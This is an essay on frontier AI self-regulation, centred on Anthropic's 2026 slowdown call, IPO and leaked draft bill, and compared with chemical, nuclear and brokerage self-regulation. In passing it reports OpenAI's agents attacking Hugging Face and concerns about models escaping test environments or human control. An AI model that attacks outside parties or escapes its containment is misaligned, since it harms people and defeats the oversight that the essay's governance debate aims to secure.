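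Critics see a contradiction in asking for a slowdown while speeding up. In the first half of June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, filed confidentially for a stock-market listing and released its most capable public model. The Next Web argues that a company gives up nothing by calling for coordination, but allows that Anthropic may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it does. In the worked example, a company that would gladly wait under a common rule and a company that has no intention of waiting both release when there is no such rule.

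Anthropic also stands to gain from some rules that would apply to every developer. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and that the company was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A limit on everyone's pace could help preserve the leader's position. That possible benefit is a good reason to let somebody else set the limit, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

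Musk supported the September essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could still keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but it would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally.

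Neither the US nor China, the two governments that matter most, wanted a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without support from either government, Anthropic continued to set its own pace.

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei explained that pace with an analogy, quoted in the Los Angeles Times. A driver used to going 60 miles an hour can suddenly go 200, and Anthropic has chosen to drive at 90 while it works out how to do so safely. That is still 50% faster than before. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That would be about 120 on Amodei's scale, though he gave the speeds as an analogy rather than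 a measurement.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, but has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

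At least 80 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, points out that the wording is vague enough for both Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement to accelerate AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded that movement, to sign. Verdon fears that Anthropic will impose safety requirements on everyone else, while other signatories think Anthropic has too few of its own. Igor Babuschkin, who also signed, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. Hendrycks said that several AI safety groups privately agreed but did not sign because they feared losing relationships or funding.

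The charge about racing has the most support. In its share filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and said this could give it a competitive advantage, according to Mint. Its chief executive says companies should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all". In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told The National that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while boasting about it to investors. Anthropic could answer that the law it wants would limit this process, but it is already presenting the process to investors as a possible advantage before such a law exists.

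The signatories are also right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. Their claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, because the company published the policy that dropped its promise to pause, and the press reported the change within days.

The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. In October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was leaked. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the company had turned its existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft left out some things it wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz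 objected that a company tells legislators what it wants when it circulates a bill, so the omissions matter.

In his November essay, published after the leak, Amodei supported stronger rules than this charge suggests. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. This is some evidence against the charge, but a company can support strong rules in an essay and seek weaker ones in a private meeting. To check for this, outsiders would need to compare Anthropic's proposed amendments with its public positions.

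Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. The closest it came to an answer was Amodei's message on the listing the next day. He promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as it took to be confident they were safe and would stay under human control. He added that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

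Investors did not seem worried by either the criticism or the promise. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, about 34% above the offer price. Many investors may have thought that careful development would make the company more valuable in the long run, or that the promise would rarely delay a product. Anthropic raised about $79 billion from the listing, which should help it survive a long delay, but it also gained many more shareholders who would lose money if a rival used that delay to overtake it.

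## Whether companies have the right to decide for others

Suppose a frontier developer had no shareholders, no rivals and excellent tests, and correctly judged that releasing a model would do more good than harm. The objection about profit and competition would not apply, but people outside the company could still ask why it got to choose how much danger they should live with.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing more than others gives someone the right to rule them (Rost, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026). A doctor may know better than a patient which operation would help, but still needs the patient's permission.

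### The argument, premise by premise

The objection can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier developer's decisions expose people outside the company to a risk of serious harm.
2. Those people have not consented to the risk.
3. They cannot remove whoever makes the decisions.
4. They have no way to appeal.
5. Nobody may set the level of serious risk for people who have not consented, cannot remove the decision-maker and cannot appeal.

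Therefore the company has no right to set that level, however good its intentions and its judgement.

Developers themselves accept that their work puts outsiders at risk. Users agree to terms of service, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack has not agreed to any. The claim that outsiders cannot remove the people who make these decisions is also fairly secure. Even Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and someone in Kenya has no vote in the company or in American elections.

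The claim about appeal is too strong. People can sue after they have been harmed, and officials sometimes act earlier. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. But an ordinary person can't start such a case and must rely on an official to do so.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the republican theory of liberty to support a similar premise. The theory holds that power over people can make them unfree even if nobody uses it. A tenant whose landlord can evict them at any moment has to be careful, however kind the landlord is. On this view, OpenAI's caution with Astra does not answer the objection, because OpenAI could have chosen otherwise.

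### Six conditions for legitimate authority

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) tests voluntary commitments against six conditions drawn mostly from political theory. It rates the White House and Seoul pledges and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Rating | Main reason |
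|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept | Failing | Companies define safety, choose the tests and interpret the results, without democratic authorisation |
| Accountability | Companies disclose their conduct, justify it to an independent body and face consequences | Failing | Outsiders learn what companies choose to tell them, and nobody can demand reasons or impose penalties |
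| Corrigibility | Outsiders can correct, limit or halt the AI system | Strained | Companies have held back their own models, but nobody else can make them do so |
| Non-domination | The people affected can challenge and override decisions | Failing | Companies rewrite their commitments without consulting those people |
| Subsidiarity | Authority rests at the lowest level that can use it effectively | Strained | One company policy applies everywhere, whatever local people prefer |
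| Institutional resilience | Backups prevent one failure from bringing down the whole arrangement | Failing | If a company's safety governance breaks down, nobody outside takes over |

Voluntary commitments did worst of the six arrangements Rost compared. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices did best, with only one strained rating. Although the UK AI Security Institute is also a public body, Rost rated it as failing on corrigibility because it cannot require a developer to change or withhold a model.

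Some of the ratings are debatable. Rost describes self-reporting as the only form of accountability, but outside evaluators and government testers had already examined some models. Under SB 53, California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which might raise the accountability rating to "strained". On corrigibility, Rost wrote that no institution could compel a developer to withdraw a model. The US government did roughly that to Anthropic two months later, so "strained" looks more accurate than "failing", the rating he thought a reviewer might prefer.

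The legitimacy rating depends less on evidence than on whether a company that sets its own risk limits counts as governing others. Rost defines failing as exercising "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation, so any private body with that kind of authority fails. Someone who sees OpenAI as an ordinary manufacturer could therefore reject the rating without disputing the facts about OpenAI.

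Rost devised the framework, gave all the ratings himself and runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. He calls for independent raters to repeat the work. He also admits that he cannot tell from his six cases whether oversight is weak because the models are so capable or because the companies designed a weak system. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but on his account the companies lack authority either way.

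### How much depends on the theory

Political philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a company could do to earn authority. In his companion paper, Rost applies their theories to an imagined superintelligent authority, but most of them can apply to a company too.

John Rawls requires those in power to give reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A developer could get closer to this by explaining in plain terms why it set a threshold where it did. Jürgen Habermas requires laws to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens, so a better explanation of a decision already taken would not meet his requirement. Philip Pettit, whose work the non-domination condition draws on, requires the people affected to have control, so a company would fail his test even with a perfect safety record.

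Other theories are more favorable to companies. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People can judge such an authority by its record without understanding all its reasoning. But someone who lives near a hospital that uses an AI model bears a risk without following any directions from the developer, so the theory doesn't fit this case well. Instrumentalists judge an institution by whether it produces just outcomes, so a company might qualify as legitimate if it did this better than elected officials would. Under both theories, outsiders must be able to measure the results, which is difficult when disasters are rare and companies choose their own evaluators.

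Fiduciary theorists don't require that people choose who acts for them, but they do require that people be able to end the arrangement. OpenAI once claimed a fiduciary duty to humanity, but humanity had no way to end the arrangement.

Sociologists use the word "legitimacy" differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats power as legitimate when the public recognises it as justified, and warns that useful technology without this recognition risks a backlash. This standard is good for predicting political trouble but weaker as a moral test, since a company could meet it through successful advertising.

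Voluntary commitments in their present form do not clearly pass any of these tests. The theories differ mainly on whether good conduct could change that. None of this rules out important decisions by unelected people. Central bankers are unelected, but legislators give them a limited mandate, question them in public and can replace their leaders. A legislature could delegate some decisions about AI to companies on similar terms, as long as it could take them back.

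### Influence over the law

Even if the public should set the limits through law, companies could keep control by shaping that law. This is called regulatory capture, in which regulated companies influence the rules, or the people who apply them, to serve their own interests. Rost points out that voluntary commitments involve no outside regulator to capture, so the danger grows as governments begin to legislate.

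The AI industry's best-funded political effort is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It has received more than $140 million since August 2025. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has said his political spending serves OpenAI's mission. By 26 October 2026, the network had spent nearly $35 million on that year's elections. It spent by far the most, $8.16 million, on opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

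Spending that much against one candidate may also discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws. But Leading the Future doesn't oppose everyone who wants AI rules. It spent $259,000 to support Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill that would replace state laws such as the RAISE Act.

Political spending is lawful, and critics of the industry can do it too, as two former members of Congress did when they founded a rival network, Public First. Money also does not guarantee influence. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, according to a report quoted by Mowshowitz. Deception is harder to defend, because voters cannot weigh an argument properly if they don't know who is making it. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked fake social media accounts to Build American AI, an offshoot of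 Leading the Future. One account posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI said such accounts were not a "core part of their strategy".

Companies can also influence law by agreeing to rules before legislators act. AI Central, a commentary site, argues that the six signatories of the 2026 Accord could write the rules and demonstrate compliance before the rules become law. Smaller developers would then have to pay for internal teams, auditors and board committees that the largest companies already have. The site overstates its case when it claims that every signatory already operates all four layers of control, because xAI has nothing comparable. Legislators can also exempt small companies by setting revenue thresholds, as California and New York did. Still, companies that write the first version of a rule have a considerable advantage over people who can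 only ask for changes.

### The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other federal agency could halt the model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

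Anthropic's draft bill angered many AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

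Cimino, replying for Anthropic, conceded the most on state law. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would change it. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law and probably needed another look.

Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but called the power to halt a model substantial and said it should be "guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz replied that officials should halt the model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. But he welcomed a provision that lets a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which the attack on Hugging Face had shown to be necessary.

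Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was more generous, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, in comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought even someone serious about safety might limit shutdown powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had good reason to fear this. An emergency order that took effect at once but expired within days unless a judge renewed it would address much of both concerns.

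How Anthropic circulated the bill is a separate problem. A company may tell legislators what it wants, but the public saw this draft only because somebody leaked it. Anthropic then promised changes within days. Publishing the draft from the start would have let critics find the same faults before congressional offices began working from it.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft asks too little of developers, while AI Central thinks AI companies' proposed rules would cost small competitors too much. Both criticisms can be true of the same law, because an audit that requires a lot of paperwork but is easy to pass would burden a startup without restraining OpenAI. Relying on self-certified evaluators is easier to criticize as weak than as burdensome, because they would compete to offer cheap audits, which don't keep small companies out.

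### What companies can say in reply

Companies make many lawful choices that endanger other people. A carmaker that sells a heavier vehicle increases the risk to pedestrians who never agreed to it, and nobody asks the carmaker for a democratic mandate. If every such choice needed the consent of everyone affected, a single objector could stop almost any new product.

This is a good reply to the fifth premise, which needs narrowing to risks that are unusually large or hard to reverse. But it helps frontier developers less than it first appears, because a carmaker works within safety standards and traffic laws that other people set. Where legislators have set no comparable limit for AI, a developer may act lawfully, but the lack of a limit doesn't mean that the public has accepted the risk.

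Companies can also point out that governments may lack competence or restraint. An elected government may have the right to decide and still decide badly, and the sudden freeze on Anthropic's models may be an example. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, calling it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain the power of large technology companies, but it makes this argument to criticize private power. If companies weaken governments by spending heavily on elections, they can't fairly use that weakness to justify governing themselves.

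The most convincing reply is that declining to decide is also a decision. A company with a finished model has to release it, delay it or delete it, and each choice affects other people. A delay might mean patients wait longer for a treatment. Nobody can reasonably ask the company to make no choice until a legislature has acted. But the company can prefer choices that the public could later reverse. Delaying a model is easier to reverse than releasing it, because the company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

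### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good test of these replies, because a company's own rule limited what a government could do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

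In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic says the Pentagon's actions have cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

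Two courts have reached different results on whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she also found the company should have had notice and a chance to respond. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

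The difference comes partly from the statutes. The law in the California case concerns threats from an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full appeals court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse's (2026) *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* suggested that the court would probably rehear the case.

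The Pentagon made a version of the legitimacy argument when it said private vendors should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought. The military answers to an elected president and Congress. Anyone who thinks companies should never decide for others has to take this argument seriously, even if they dislike surveillance.

The argument is weaker here than against the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic was refusing to help, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier, whereas bystanders cannot opt out of a released model's risks. A refusal becomes more like a veto if only a few companies can supply the technology and all of them refuse. The appeals court also worried that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude itself, so a customer may be unable to remove them.

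The dispute supports the reply about governments' restraint. A judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for what it said, and the company's rule may have protected people whom the government wanted to be free to watch. But Anthropic could challenge the government in court, and it won one of its two cases. Judge Lin held that the company was entitled to notice and a hearing before the government acted. People exposed to a frontier model have no comparable right before its developer releases it.

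Anthropic could not have avoided the decision, because accepting "all lawful uses" would also have been a choice with consequences for the people under surveillance. Yet its rule against mass surveillance protected them only weakly, since the company had already given up its other restrictions in the negotiations and could have given up the remaining two as well. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, their protection would no longer depend on a supplier's willingness to refuse.

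## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Other industries have decades of experience with how often companies keep promises that nobody forces them to keep. Chemical manufacturers adopted a common safety programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. American brokers regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

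| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Bhopal and falling public trust | Three Mile Island | Congress's reform of the securities markets in the 1930s |
| Who inspects | Nobody from outside at first; outside certifiers from 2005 | INPO's staff and engineers from other utilities | FINRA's own examiners |
| What happens to a bad performer | Pressure from other members; expulsion is possible | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, higher insurance premiums, a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
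| What it measures | At first, members' own progress in adopting the codes; later also injuries and emissions | Plant performance, including safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation | Disciplinary cases, fines and money returned to customers |

Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries the public thinks are unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Frontier AI is arguably such an industry.

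### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Bhopal damaged the reputations of Union Carbide, which owned the plant, and of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Large companies realised that they could not repair the industry's reputation alone, and in 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, their US trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

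The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but set no targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and using less office paper might count. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

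King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database of mandatory toxic emissions reports. They gave more weight to chemicals with lower limits on how much a plant can spill before it must tell the authorities. Across the 246 chemicals, a pound of one with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and type.

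Responsible Care had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and then improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record in other years, partly because this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme made its members cleaner, but it doesn't establish that membership made them worse.

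The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same decade. This is weak evidence that the association's programme worked, because non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look like careful ones.

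Bhopal was an accident, though, and routine emissions are a poor guide to the risk of another one. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the programme improved safety. Companies choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. They therefore looked at companies that had become more likely to join because regulators were pressing them about pollution. They assumed that this pressure did not itself affect accidents at individual plants, which is debatable, since a manager in trouble over pollution may also tighten safety. Even so, the result is a reason not to dismiss the programme.

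From 2005 members also had to be certified by an outside body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members before and after this change, using 1,136 facilities. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that a study can miss a real effect. But a certifier can also confirm that a company has a procedure without making anyone follow it, so the finding is still a concern for the 2026 Accord, which relies heavily on outside auditors.

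The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, measures more than it used to. It described 2023 as its members' safest year, with no deaths among employees or contractors, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program*. These figures compare members with their own past, a comparison that would also have made the programme look successful in the 1990s.

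### Nuclear utilities and their confidential grades

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict rules from a public regulator. Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest short account of how INPO works. The commission wanted the oil industry to create a similar body.

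INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest were engineers from other companies who joined for one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the plant. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how staff trained, reported mistakes and corrected them. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

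INPO then gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, although no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. One chief executive said this process made all the industry's leaders concentrate on "the poor performer". The other executives had reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere could have threatened all their plants.

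Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurance company could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. From December 1984 INPO reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. It pressed the owner privately for years, sending letters, holding meetings and scheduling more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns eventually led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

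Rees's classic study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited economic competition between them. The NRC, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a utility that ignored its peers.

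The safety data fit Rees's account, but they can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Over three decades, automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common and the industry's record on radiation improved severalfold. But every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also became more intrusive after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Chemical emissions also fell sharply during Responsible Care, but the comparison with non-members suggests that the programme caused little of that decline.

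Peach Bottom is better evidence than these trends because it shows INPO changing what happened at a plant. But it is only one case, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to find others or to check whether the grades were too generous. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

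### Brokers and FINRA

FINRA is much closer to a public regulator. At the end of 2024 it oversaw 3,249 firms, which fund it through fees, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to it.

FINRA drafts rules for its members, but the SEC has to approve them. In September 2026, the SEC approved a rule on brokers' outside activities that focuses on investment-related work, which is more likely to harm customers (WilmerHale, *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule*, 2026). FINRA's staff also examine firms and monitor trading for signs of manipulation. In 2025 that monitoring covered all trading in US-listed shares and options.

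When FINRA finds a breach, it can fine a firm, make it repay customers, or suspend or expel it. In 2024 it filed 730 disciplinary actions, barred 182 people and expelled four firms, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Expulsion usually ends a broker's business, so it is a far more serious threat than expulsion from a chemical trade association. Fines totaled $74.2 million in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA plans its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, so it has less reason to punish people for the money.

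Critics attack FINRA on several grounds. Its disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025*. Lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* say that since 2020 formal actions against small firms have risen by more than 90%, while those against large firms have fallen by about 32%. This could mean that FINRA goes easy on powerful members or that large firms have become better at following the rules.

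A fall in the number of cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that examiners are missing more, so case counts can't show whether enforcement works. *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026) also warns that such statistics are an imperfect guide. But that review, which FINRA commissioned, relied on meetings and personal judgement rather than data. FINRA publishes a lot about its activity but much less evidence of how much harm to investors it prevents.

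Other critics think FINRA has too much power. In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house system of fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). Others worry that the industry will capture FINRA. After the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor in 1996, the organisation had to give members of the public a majority on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). Demis Hassabis proposed a FINRA-like body for AI with a mostly independent board. If that body followed FINRA's example, developers might ask for control of the board thirty years after the scandal that had kept them from having it.

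### Inspection

Of the three industries, the two with regular outside inspections and a public authority behind them show stronger evidence of changes in members' behaviour than Responsible Care did in its first decade. This matches research by Andrew King, summarised in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which finds that effective programmes have impartial evaluation and some outside power to discipline members. However, three industries are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides how they regulate themselves.

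Frontier developers could copy INPO's use of inspectors from rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and rivals have expertise that outside evaluators often lack. Developers could also afford it. INPO paid industry salaries so that it could hire good people, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, which is small beside what AI companies spend.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Nuclear plants use a few known designs, so a visiting engineer learns little that would help a competitor. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. The oil spill commission heard a similar worry about drilling technology. AI companies could use permanent inspectors for the most sensitive work and bar them from joining a rival for some time afterwards.

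AI also changes too fast for INPO's timetable. A developer may release several generations of models in two years, and a test that was difficult for one may be useless for the next. But much of what INPO inspects, such as whether staff report mistakes and whether managers act on warnings, matters for any model. INPO's method might therefore work better for inspecting AI companies than for testing their products.

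### Expulsion, fines and insurance

Expulsion from SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would embarrass a developer but might do it little other harm. Expulsion would matter much more if customers, insurers or the law required membership, as they do in the other industries. Competition law may also limit the penalties that rivals can impose on each other, which King and Lenox give as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

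Fines for AI developers would have to be far larger than FINRA's, which in 2025 totaled about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised by listing its shares. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay a model, a fine works only if it exceeds what the company gains by going ahead, which could be billions of dollars for a leading developer.

Insurance worked for nuclear power partly because an accident that endangers the neighbours also tends to wreck an expensive reactor. The utilities' mutual insurer covers damage to the plant, the clean-up and the loss of power, so a utility that protects its property protects the public too. Insurance would be harder to use as a substitute in AI, because a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital leaves its developer's data centres intact. Insurers could charge developers to cover harm to other people, but only if the law made developers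 pay for that harm, and they would have few past disasters from which to calculate a price.

### A shared fate

Nuclear executives helped weak rivals because they feared they would suffer for those rivals' mistakes. AI companies have some of the same fear, since a catastrophe at one could bring strict laws for all. But they also compete fiercely for customers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a worried business could move to Anthropic. Four months later, investors were paying well above the offer price for Anthropic's shares. A developer may therefore gain from a rival's moderate accident and suffer only from a catastrophic one.

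A self-regulatory body can also weaken the fear that led companies to create it, which is that they will be harmed by each other's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased once companies had a self-regulatory body. That is good for the companies, but if SAFA persuaded the public to blame only the developer responsible for an accident, developers would have less reason to police one another.

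### A public authority that can step in

The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and disciplinary decisions, and it can also take work away from self-regulators. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of securities trading that 29 self-regulatory bodies jointly run. The SEC concluded that splitting control among so many owners had made the system hard to manage, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

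A regulator is not much use if it leaves companies to judge their own risks. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks do this under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns and others failed to see how badly a fall in house prices could hurt them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

Frontier AI has no close equivalent of the NRC. The US government showed that it can intervene when it froze Anthropic's models, but the freeze was improvised. If a SAFA inspector found problems like Peach Bottom's at an AI developer, it is unclear whom they could call.

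### Measurement and rival states

King and Lenox could check Responsible Care only because federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. Emissions and reactor shutdowns are fairly easy to count, but AI developers have no agreed way to count how often models escape their test environments or help with an attack. The disasters that people fear most have not happened, so nobody can see whether they are becoming less likely. Without such numbers, a self-regulatory body for AI would probably measure whether companies had adopted the recommended practices, as Responsible Care did at first.

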